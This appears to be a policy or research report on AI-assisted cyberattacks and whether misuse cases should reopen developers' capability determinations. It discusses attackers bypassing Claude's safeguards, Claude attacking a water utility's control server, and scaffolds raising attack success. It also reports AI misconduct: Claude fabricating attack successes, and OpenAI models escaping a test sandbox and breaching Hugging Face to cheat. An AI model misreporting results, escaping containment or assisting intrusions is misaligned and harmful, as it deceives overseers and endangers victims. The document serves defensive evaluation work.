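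SC Media reported the tax authority's denial. These denials are not strong evidence against Gambit's account, because an institution that had missed an intrusion would probably deny it too. But Gambit's evidence came from the attacker's side, and some of the successes Claude reported during the 2025 espionage campaign were fabricated, so confirmation from the victims would still be valuable.

Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes the stolen tax data as 195 million "citizen records", but Mexico has only about 130 million people. The total must therefore include companies, dead people or duplicates.

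The attacks Gambit describes are relevant to the example of extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions in Anthropic's Cyber Operations entry, which was still in force at the time. If Gambit is right, the campaign was extensive, reaching nine organisations, and at least one alleged victim, the electoral institute, failed to find the breach. However, poor monitoring could explain that failure as easily as a stealthy attacker could, and the person directing Claude did much of the orchestrating.

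### The developers' responses

According to Claims Journal, an Anthropic representative said that the hacker had kept trying until they bypassed Claude's safeguards, though Claude had still refused some requests. The representative added that Anthropic used examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that Opus 4.6 included probes that could disrupt misuse. Anthropic therefore treated the case as a failure of safeguards. It did not say which model the hacker had used, so outsiders cannot compare the logs with that model's system card.

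OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to violate its usage policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Gambit's technical report is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tools refused. According to SOCRadar, the attacker's software sent data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The data included passwords and access keys. The model returned 2,597 structured reports that helped the attacker decide what to do next.

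OpenAI may have meant only the requests it recognised as malicious. A request to analyse a server's settings can look like ordinary maintenance, so the model could have refused the hacker's open requests for help and still processed this data. Even then, OpenAI's statement was misleading about how much its models had contributed. The recovered files revealed this to outsiders, who could not have learned it from the statement alone.

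SOCRadar's findings don't show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-4.1's cyber capability. SOCRadar writes that ChatGPT helped to remove a "bottleneck", which is almost the same language that OpenAI uses for its High capability level. But GPT-4.1 sorted and interpreted information, while Claude Code and the operator carried out the attacks. OpenAI's examples of High capability are much more demanding. If summarising server data were enough to reach High, many models that could not break into anything themselves would qualify.

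### Where the attacks failed

The firewall attacker failed repeatedly, according to their notes, because services had the latest security updates, necessary network ports were closed, or the flaws did not apply to the victim's software. They described one victim's key systems as "well-protected" in their final assessment and found no way to exploit them. The attacker usually moved on to an easier target when they met stronger defences.

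OpenAI's High level does not cover Claude or DeepSeek, but it refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so these failures are useful evidence about models of this generation. A model that could automate whole attacks on such targets should need little help from its operator. This operator relied on AI at every stage and still failed, which suggests that the models could not automate such attacks when used this way.

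But the operator had little reason to persist, because thousands of other targets were available and moving on was probably easier than spending days on a difficult network. A better scaffold or a more skilled operator might also have achieved more with the same models. The failures are therefore better evidence of what a low-skilled criminal could achieve than of the models' limits.

AWS's findings also cast doubt on how broadly Anthropic's September claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" applies. AWS found that AI helped this unskilled operator attack organisations in dozens of countries, but the attacks remained unsophisticated, and AWS described the operator's progress inside networks as shallow.

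Another failure in the Mexican campaign occurred at the water utility serving the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the files from this intrusion. *AI in the Breach* reports that Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI, and concluded that Claude had been the "primary technical executor". One script had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude also turned a basic system for controlling compromised machines into a much more capable one within two days.

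After the attacker entered the utility's office network in January, Claude found a server connected to the equipment that monitors and controls the water system. The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment or meaningful knowledge of it. Claude identified the server as important without being told, read the manufacturer's documentation and made a large automated attempt to guess the password. Every guess failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

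Here Claude supplied knowledge that the operator lacked and identified a new target. That is stronger evidence of uplift than faster coding would be, because a person working alone might have overlooked the server. Dragos still concluded that current models do not give attackers new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

The failed login attempt doesn't show that Claude was unable to attack a hardened target, because the server's login page had only a modest defence. It asked for a single password, and an unusual one may have been enough to stop the attack. SOCRadar gives better evidence from elsewhere in the utility, where the attacker tried several ways to move between machines and made little progress. It credits regular updates, careful password handling and protections on connections between computers. These ordinary precautions seem to have limited the damage without preventing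 the break-in. Dragos calls the breach of the office network "significant", and the attacker stole procurement records.

### What investigators can recover

Evidence from a victim's computers can be less conclusive about whether AI was used than the attacker's own files. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, investigated an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The attacker repeatedly failed to copy password data and revised a series of numbered scripts. Unit 42 considered this pattern consistent with language model use, but people also number their scripts and fix them by trial and error.

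The attackers' server provided firmer evidence because it hosted NextChat, a program for using several AI models through one interface. Unit 42 concluded that the attackers had relied on models to write scripts that worked around their failures. The program's presence makes that conclusion more likely, but does not establish which model wrote a particular script. The Claude conversations recovered in Gambit's case are much more useful for judging a model because they connect specific requests with the agent's actions.

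More careful attackers can prevent investigators from recovering such records. In another investigation, Unit 42 found that an attacker had configured four AI coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but it could not verify all use of the tools because the attacker had limited what the system stored. Finding AI tools on a computer suggests that the attacker intended to use them, and perhaps did, but does not establish what a model contributed to an intrusion.

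Outside investigators therefore learn most about careless attackers. Gambit has continued to find cases, including a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organisations in late June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. But a skilled intelligence service is less likely to leave its conversations and tools on an open server, so the failures of low-skilled operators are a poor guide to what expert groups can do with the same models. The developer's own logs may be the only detailed record of what a model did for an expert group.

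## What a misuse report can establish about a model's capability

An intrusion carried out with AI depends on the model, the scaffold around it and the person directing them, while a developer's determination concerns the model. An intrusion can therefore contradict a determination only if we can separate the model's contribution from the rest and that contribution is something the developer said the model couldn't do.

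Investigators also need to confirm what the operation achieved. Claude reported false successes during the 2025 espionage campaign, and Mexican institutions denied breaches that Gambit attributed to a hacker using Claude. A victim could confirm that an intruder got in, but that would not show whether the model did the difficult part.

### Separating the model, the scaffold and the operator

The best way to separate the three is to change one and keep the other two the same. Real attacks don't provide that comparison, but controlled experiments can. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) extended the scaffold study by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic to 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They counted an attack as a success if it obtained at least one critical asset. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks when it had a command line and a prompt that an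 expert had helped write, and on 37 when it had the Incalmo scaffold.

Both tests used the same model, so the scaffold made the difference. With Incalmo, smaller models also succeeded on most of the networks, and Singer and colleagues concluded that the scaffold's design mattered more than the model's size. But a scaffold needs a model that can use it. On ten of the networks, the researchers tried Caldera, a MITRE program that simulates attacks without a language model, and it was largely unable to complete them. This comparison is rough, because Caldera differs from Incalmo in more than lacking a model. Still, if a model and a scaffold achieve little alone but a lot together, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

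Sonnet 4 was one of the models available during the 2025 campaigns. Its 37 successes relied on known weaknesses and don't contradict the May determination, which was about catastrophes. But they are further evidence that a test with a plain command line can understate what an attacker could achieve.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow for good scaffolds in their tests, so their determinations are claims about what a model can do inside one. If an attacker's scaffold brings a model up to a cyber level, the model had reached that level in the sense the framework intends, and the developer's tests missed it. The developer therefore can't defend its determination by saying that the scaffold, not its model, made the attack possible.

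The same reasoning appears in research on testing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a benchmark's scaffold is only one of many that attackers might use, and that they may build better ones. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out what a developer would have to prove to claim that a model is incapable of dangerous hacking. For the most demanding threats, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, the scaffold and the model's extra training until further work brings little benefit.

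Two narrower versions of the scaffold defence are stronger. A developer could show that the attackers had something no realistic attacker in its threat model would have. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that has a private database of software flaws, which a developer could not use in its tests. Or the developer could show that the scaffold would have worked just as well with a much older model. This second argument would be strong where a framework measures uplift against existing AI tools, because the newer model would have added nothing, but weak where a level simply describes what a model can do.

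The effect of an operator's help depends on the level, because some levels exclude human help and others assume it. Meta's first cyber threshold requires an attack, automated from start to finish, on a corporate network that follows best security practice, so a case in which an operator had to rescue the agent falls below it. Microsoft's High level covers models that give "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill, so it matters what the operator could do before using the model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticize many thresholds for not specifying whether they apply to the model alone or to a model used by a novice or an expert. They warn that developers who leave experts out of their tests may underestimate the risk.

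Writers can easily get an operator's skill wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe the 2025 data extortionist as having "limited technical skills", although Anthropic called the same person sophisticated. Their description makes the case look like much stronger evidence of uplift, because it suggests that AI gave a beginner new abilities rather than helping an experienced criminal work faster.

Attacks that nobody ordered avoid part of this problem. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which an intern wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. An operator's skill can't explain the intrusion, although OpenAI's software and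 computing power may explain some of it.

### An illustration of uplift

The number of victims in the extortion campaign isn't enough to calculate Claude's uplift. We also need to know how many organisations the operator could have broken into without Claude, which Anthropic never estimated. Suppose that the operator broke into all 17 organisations in a month. If the operator could have managed five without Claude, then Claude increased the operator's output by a factor of 3.4 (17 ÷ 5). If the operator could have managed 15, the factor would be only 1.1, and if the operator could have managed one, it would be 17.

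Even a reliable factor of 3.4 could describe quite different improvements. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish three types of uplift. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks, efficacy uplift is an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Invented figures for the same operator show how the first two can produce identical results:

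| Situation | Attempts in a month | Chance of success | Victims | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 50 | 10% | 5 | None |
| Agent makes more attempts | 170 | 10% | 17 | Volume, 3.4 times |
| Agent makes better attempts | 50 | 34% | 17 | Efficacy, 3.4 times |
| Agent does some of both | 100 | 17% | 17 | Volume, 2 times; efficacy, 1.7 times |

If the agent only makes more attempts, it may be no better at hacking than the operator. A higher chance of success against the same kind of target suggests more skill, or at least more persistence. Both can happen without the agent breaking into anything the operator couldn't have broken into alone. If all 17 victims were as poorly defended as the original five, the agent didn't help the operator breach harder targets, so target uplift is zero.

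Jackson and colleagues collected thresholds from developers' frameworks, and these give a good idea of which levels such a gain would meet. The answers below assume that the agent only increased the number of attacks and that the victims had weak defences.

| What the level measures | Example | Whether a gain of 3.4 times meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | OpenAI's 2023 draft: more than double the productivity on key hacking tasks | Yes, if the saving was on those tasks |
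| Reduced cost | Magic, a developer of AI coding tools: a tenfold cut in what an expert spends to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure | No, because the gain is too small and the targets are too easy |
| Greater scale | OpenAI's High level: removing bottlenecks to scaling operations | Arguably, although neither of OpenAI's two examples clearly fits |
| Difficulty of the target | Meta's first threshold: a well-protected corporate network | No |
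| Total harm | Google DeepMind's level from September 2025: more expected harm "at severe scale" | Only if many attackers gained as much |

The clearest match is with a test that OpenAI has removed, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The case would meet Magic's tenfold threshold only if the operator could have managed no more than 1.7 victims a month without the model and the attacks were of the kind the threshold covers.

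A capability level based on total harm can't be assessed from a single case. Murray and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage from each success. A report on one operator may help estimate the number of attempts and the chance of success, but it doesn't show how many other people have made the same gain. If 1,000 criminals each went from 5 victims a month to 17, there would be 12,000 more victims every month, even if none of the criminals did anything technically impressive.

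Experts seem to find scale particularly hard to estimate. When nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one ransomware scenario for Murray and colleagues, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as raising an attacker to a higher level of skill and leave larger or more frequent attacks to later research, so by their definition an expert who attacks 3.4 times as many easy targets has received no uplift.

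### Why a success proves more than an absence of reports

A single counterexample disproves a claim that a model cannot do something. If a developer says that a model can't conduct a mostly autonomous attack, and it then conducts one with a realistic scaffold, the claim is false, however many tests the model failed and however low its success rate. As the calculation for 30 targets showed, a model that usually fails can still get into a few organisations.

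A misuse report can most easily disprove a flat statement about what a model can't do, like the one Anthropic made when it quoted its red teamers on Sonnet 4.5. Few determinations are that simple. Anthropic's 2025 statements about catastrophes, for example, could still be true after dozens of ordinary break-ins.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. When Claude Mythos Preview could not finish a cyber range simulating industrial control systems, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems. The model had got stuck in the office network that came before them.

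An absence of reported misuse is even weaker evidence about a model's capability. Attackers may not have tried, may have preferred another company's model, or may have succeeded without anybody noticing. A model can also be good at part of an attack without reported attacks increasing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe this happening with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Researchers had found that language models were good at writing such messages, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. Another group's count of phishing dropped sharply that year after a provider of free web domains shut down, which suggests that writing the emails had not been what limited the criminals.

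A misuse report is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a lack of reports, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose that, before any reports appear, a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability. If the model has it, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody publishes a convincing misuse case within a year. If the model lacks it, there is still a 5 percent chance of a report that wrongly credits the model with it. A year without reports then lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50 to about 42 percent (0.70 ÷ 1.65), while a report raises it to about 86 percent (0.30 ÷ 0.35).

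That second result depends heavily on how often a model is wrongly credited in reports. If the chance of a mistaken report is 20 percent instead of 5 percent, a report raises the probability only to 60 percent. A vague account of a break-in is therefore weak evidence, but an account can be very strong evidence if it has enough detail to rule out a talented operator or an unusually helpful scaffold as the explanation.

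### Whether field evidence should reopen a determination

Lukošiūtė and Swanda worry mostly that people will read high test scores as proof of serious danger. This is the opposite of the charge that developers understate their models, which their paper's title might seem to support. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 requests for help with common hacking tasks. The models complied with at least 90 percent and answered between 33 and 55 percent correctly. The researchers still judged the risk moderate, because this help sped up known techniques but didn't enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks.

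The paper's conclusion about those chat assistants is too old to apply to the agents in the recent cases, but its method is still useful. The paper uses threat reports to judge which attackers adopt a capability and how much harm it does, and recommends that researchers compare the capability with what attackers could do without AI. It does not propose that a developer revise its determination of a model's capability level after a misuse report.

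The Frontier Model Forum gives field evidence a larger role. Its February 2026 report recommends using incident reports to update threat models and safeguards, and basing determinations on "multiple cyber evaluations and sources of evidence", which could include a real intrusion. However, it doesn't say that a misuse case should reopen a determination, or how much weight the case should have relative to the tests.

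CSIS says evaluators should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what a particular attacker can already do. They should identify which obstacle the model removes, how that changes the attack's speed, scale or reliability, and what human help is still necessary. Most misuse reports leave this information out.

For government agencies that buy AI systems, CSIS recommends incident reports, audit logs and reassessment "after material changes in model performance". A misuse case doesn't fit that last condition well, because it may reveal that an unchanged model was more capable than its developer thought. An agency could interpret the condition broadly, but it would be better to list new evidence as a reason for reassessment.

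Goemans and colleagues come closest to such a rule. Their template requires developers to monitor attacks after release, to have a written procedure for revising the safety argument if monitoring uncovers new risks, and to be able to take the model offline quickly, though they acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. They tie the monitoring mainly to new kinds of attack and leave familiar kinds to tests before release. Anthropic said the 2025 espionage campaign involved no fundamentally new techniques, so a developer could follow the template without treating that campaign as a reason to revise the safety argument.

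Jackson and colleagues object to treating thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and propose using Bayesian networks instead. These are diagrams that link uncertain facts by probabilities, so that new evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network. Each misuse case would then shift an estimate of risk, and nobody would have to decide whether one case was enough to overturn a determination. But experts would have to supply many of the starting probabilities, and the disagreements that Murray and colleagues found suggest that the experts' estimates could differ widely.

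If a confirmed case appears to show a model exceeding its developer's stated capability level, the developer should repeat the relevant tests with a scaffold like the attackers' and publish the results. This would prevent the developer from treating every case as purely a failure of safeguards, without assuming that its original assessment was wrong.

### Facts that would settle a case

A misuse report could disclose enough to test a determination without naming victims or publishing anything that would help another attacker. It would need to include the following:

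- The exact model version. Readers cannot tell which system card applies without it. Anthropic did not give it for the extortion campaign, the espionage campaign or the cases it published in September 2026.
- Attempts and successes at each stage. These should include attacks that the agent abandoned and successes that it reported falsely. Readers could then distinguish a model that rarely fails from one that made a great many attempts.
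- The defences the agent met. A broad description would do, such as whether the victim had installed security updates, required a second login step and monitored its network. Many levels depend on whether a target was well protected.
- Human decisions. A count of prompts is not enough. The report should separate permission to continue from corrections and from ideas that the agent had failed to produce, and describe any evidence of what the operator could already do.
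- The results of a replay on a cyber range. Testers would rebuild the main features of a victim's network and see what the same model could do there under controlled conditions.

Developers already publish much of this information for their own tests, as Anthropic did when it tested Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated Equifax network. Anthropic has not published comparable figures for any intrusion by criminals or spies.

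Replaying the attack would do the most to separate the model's contribution from those of the scaffold and the operator. Testers could run the model with a plain command line and then with a copy of the attackers' scaffold, each time with and without a person approving the main steps. If the model succeeded unattended in the copied scaffold, the developer could no longer attribute the success to the operator. If it succeeded only when a person corrected its mistakes, the case would be weak evidence of autonomy, though it might still be good evidence of uplift. Testers should also give the same task to an older model and an ordinary automated program to measure how much the newer model added.

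Recreating an attack to test a model is practical, at least in some cases. Singer and colleagues based one of their test networks on public reports of the 2017 Equifax breach, and successful attacks with their scaffold took less than an hour and cost no more than $15 in model fees. Rebuilding the network and the attackers' software would be the main expense. An outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could do the work from the developer's records and publish only the success rates.

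A replay would still be an imperfect copy of the real attack, because attackers' records may not show why an attempt failed and victims may refuse to describe their defences. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber ranges usually have no defenders, so a model might do better in a replay than against an alert security team. Testers could partly correct for this by adding the defences known from the real case and repeating the attack enough times to measure how often it succeeds.
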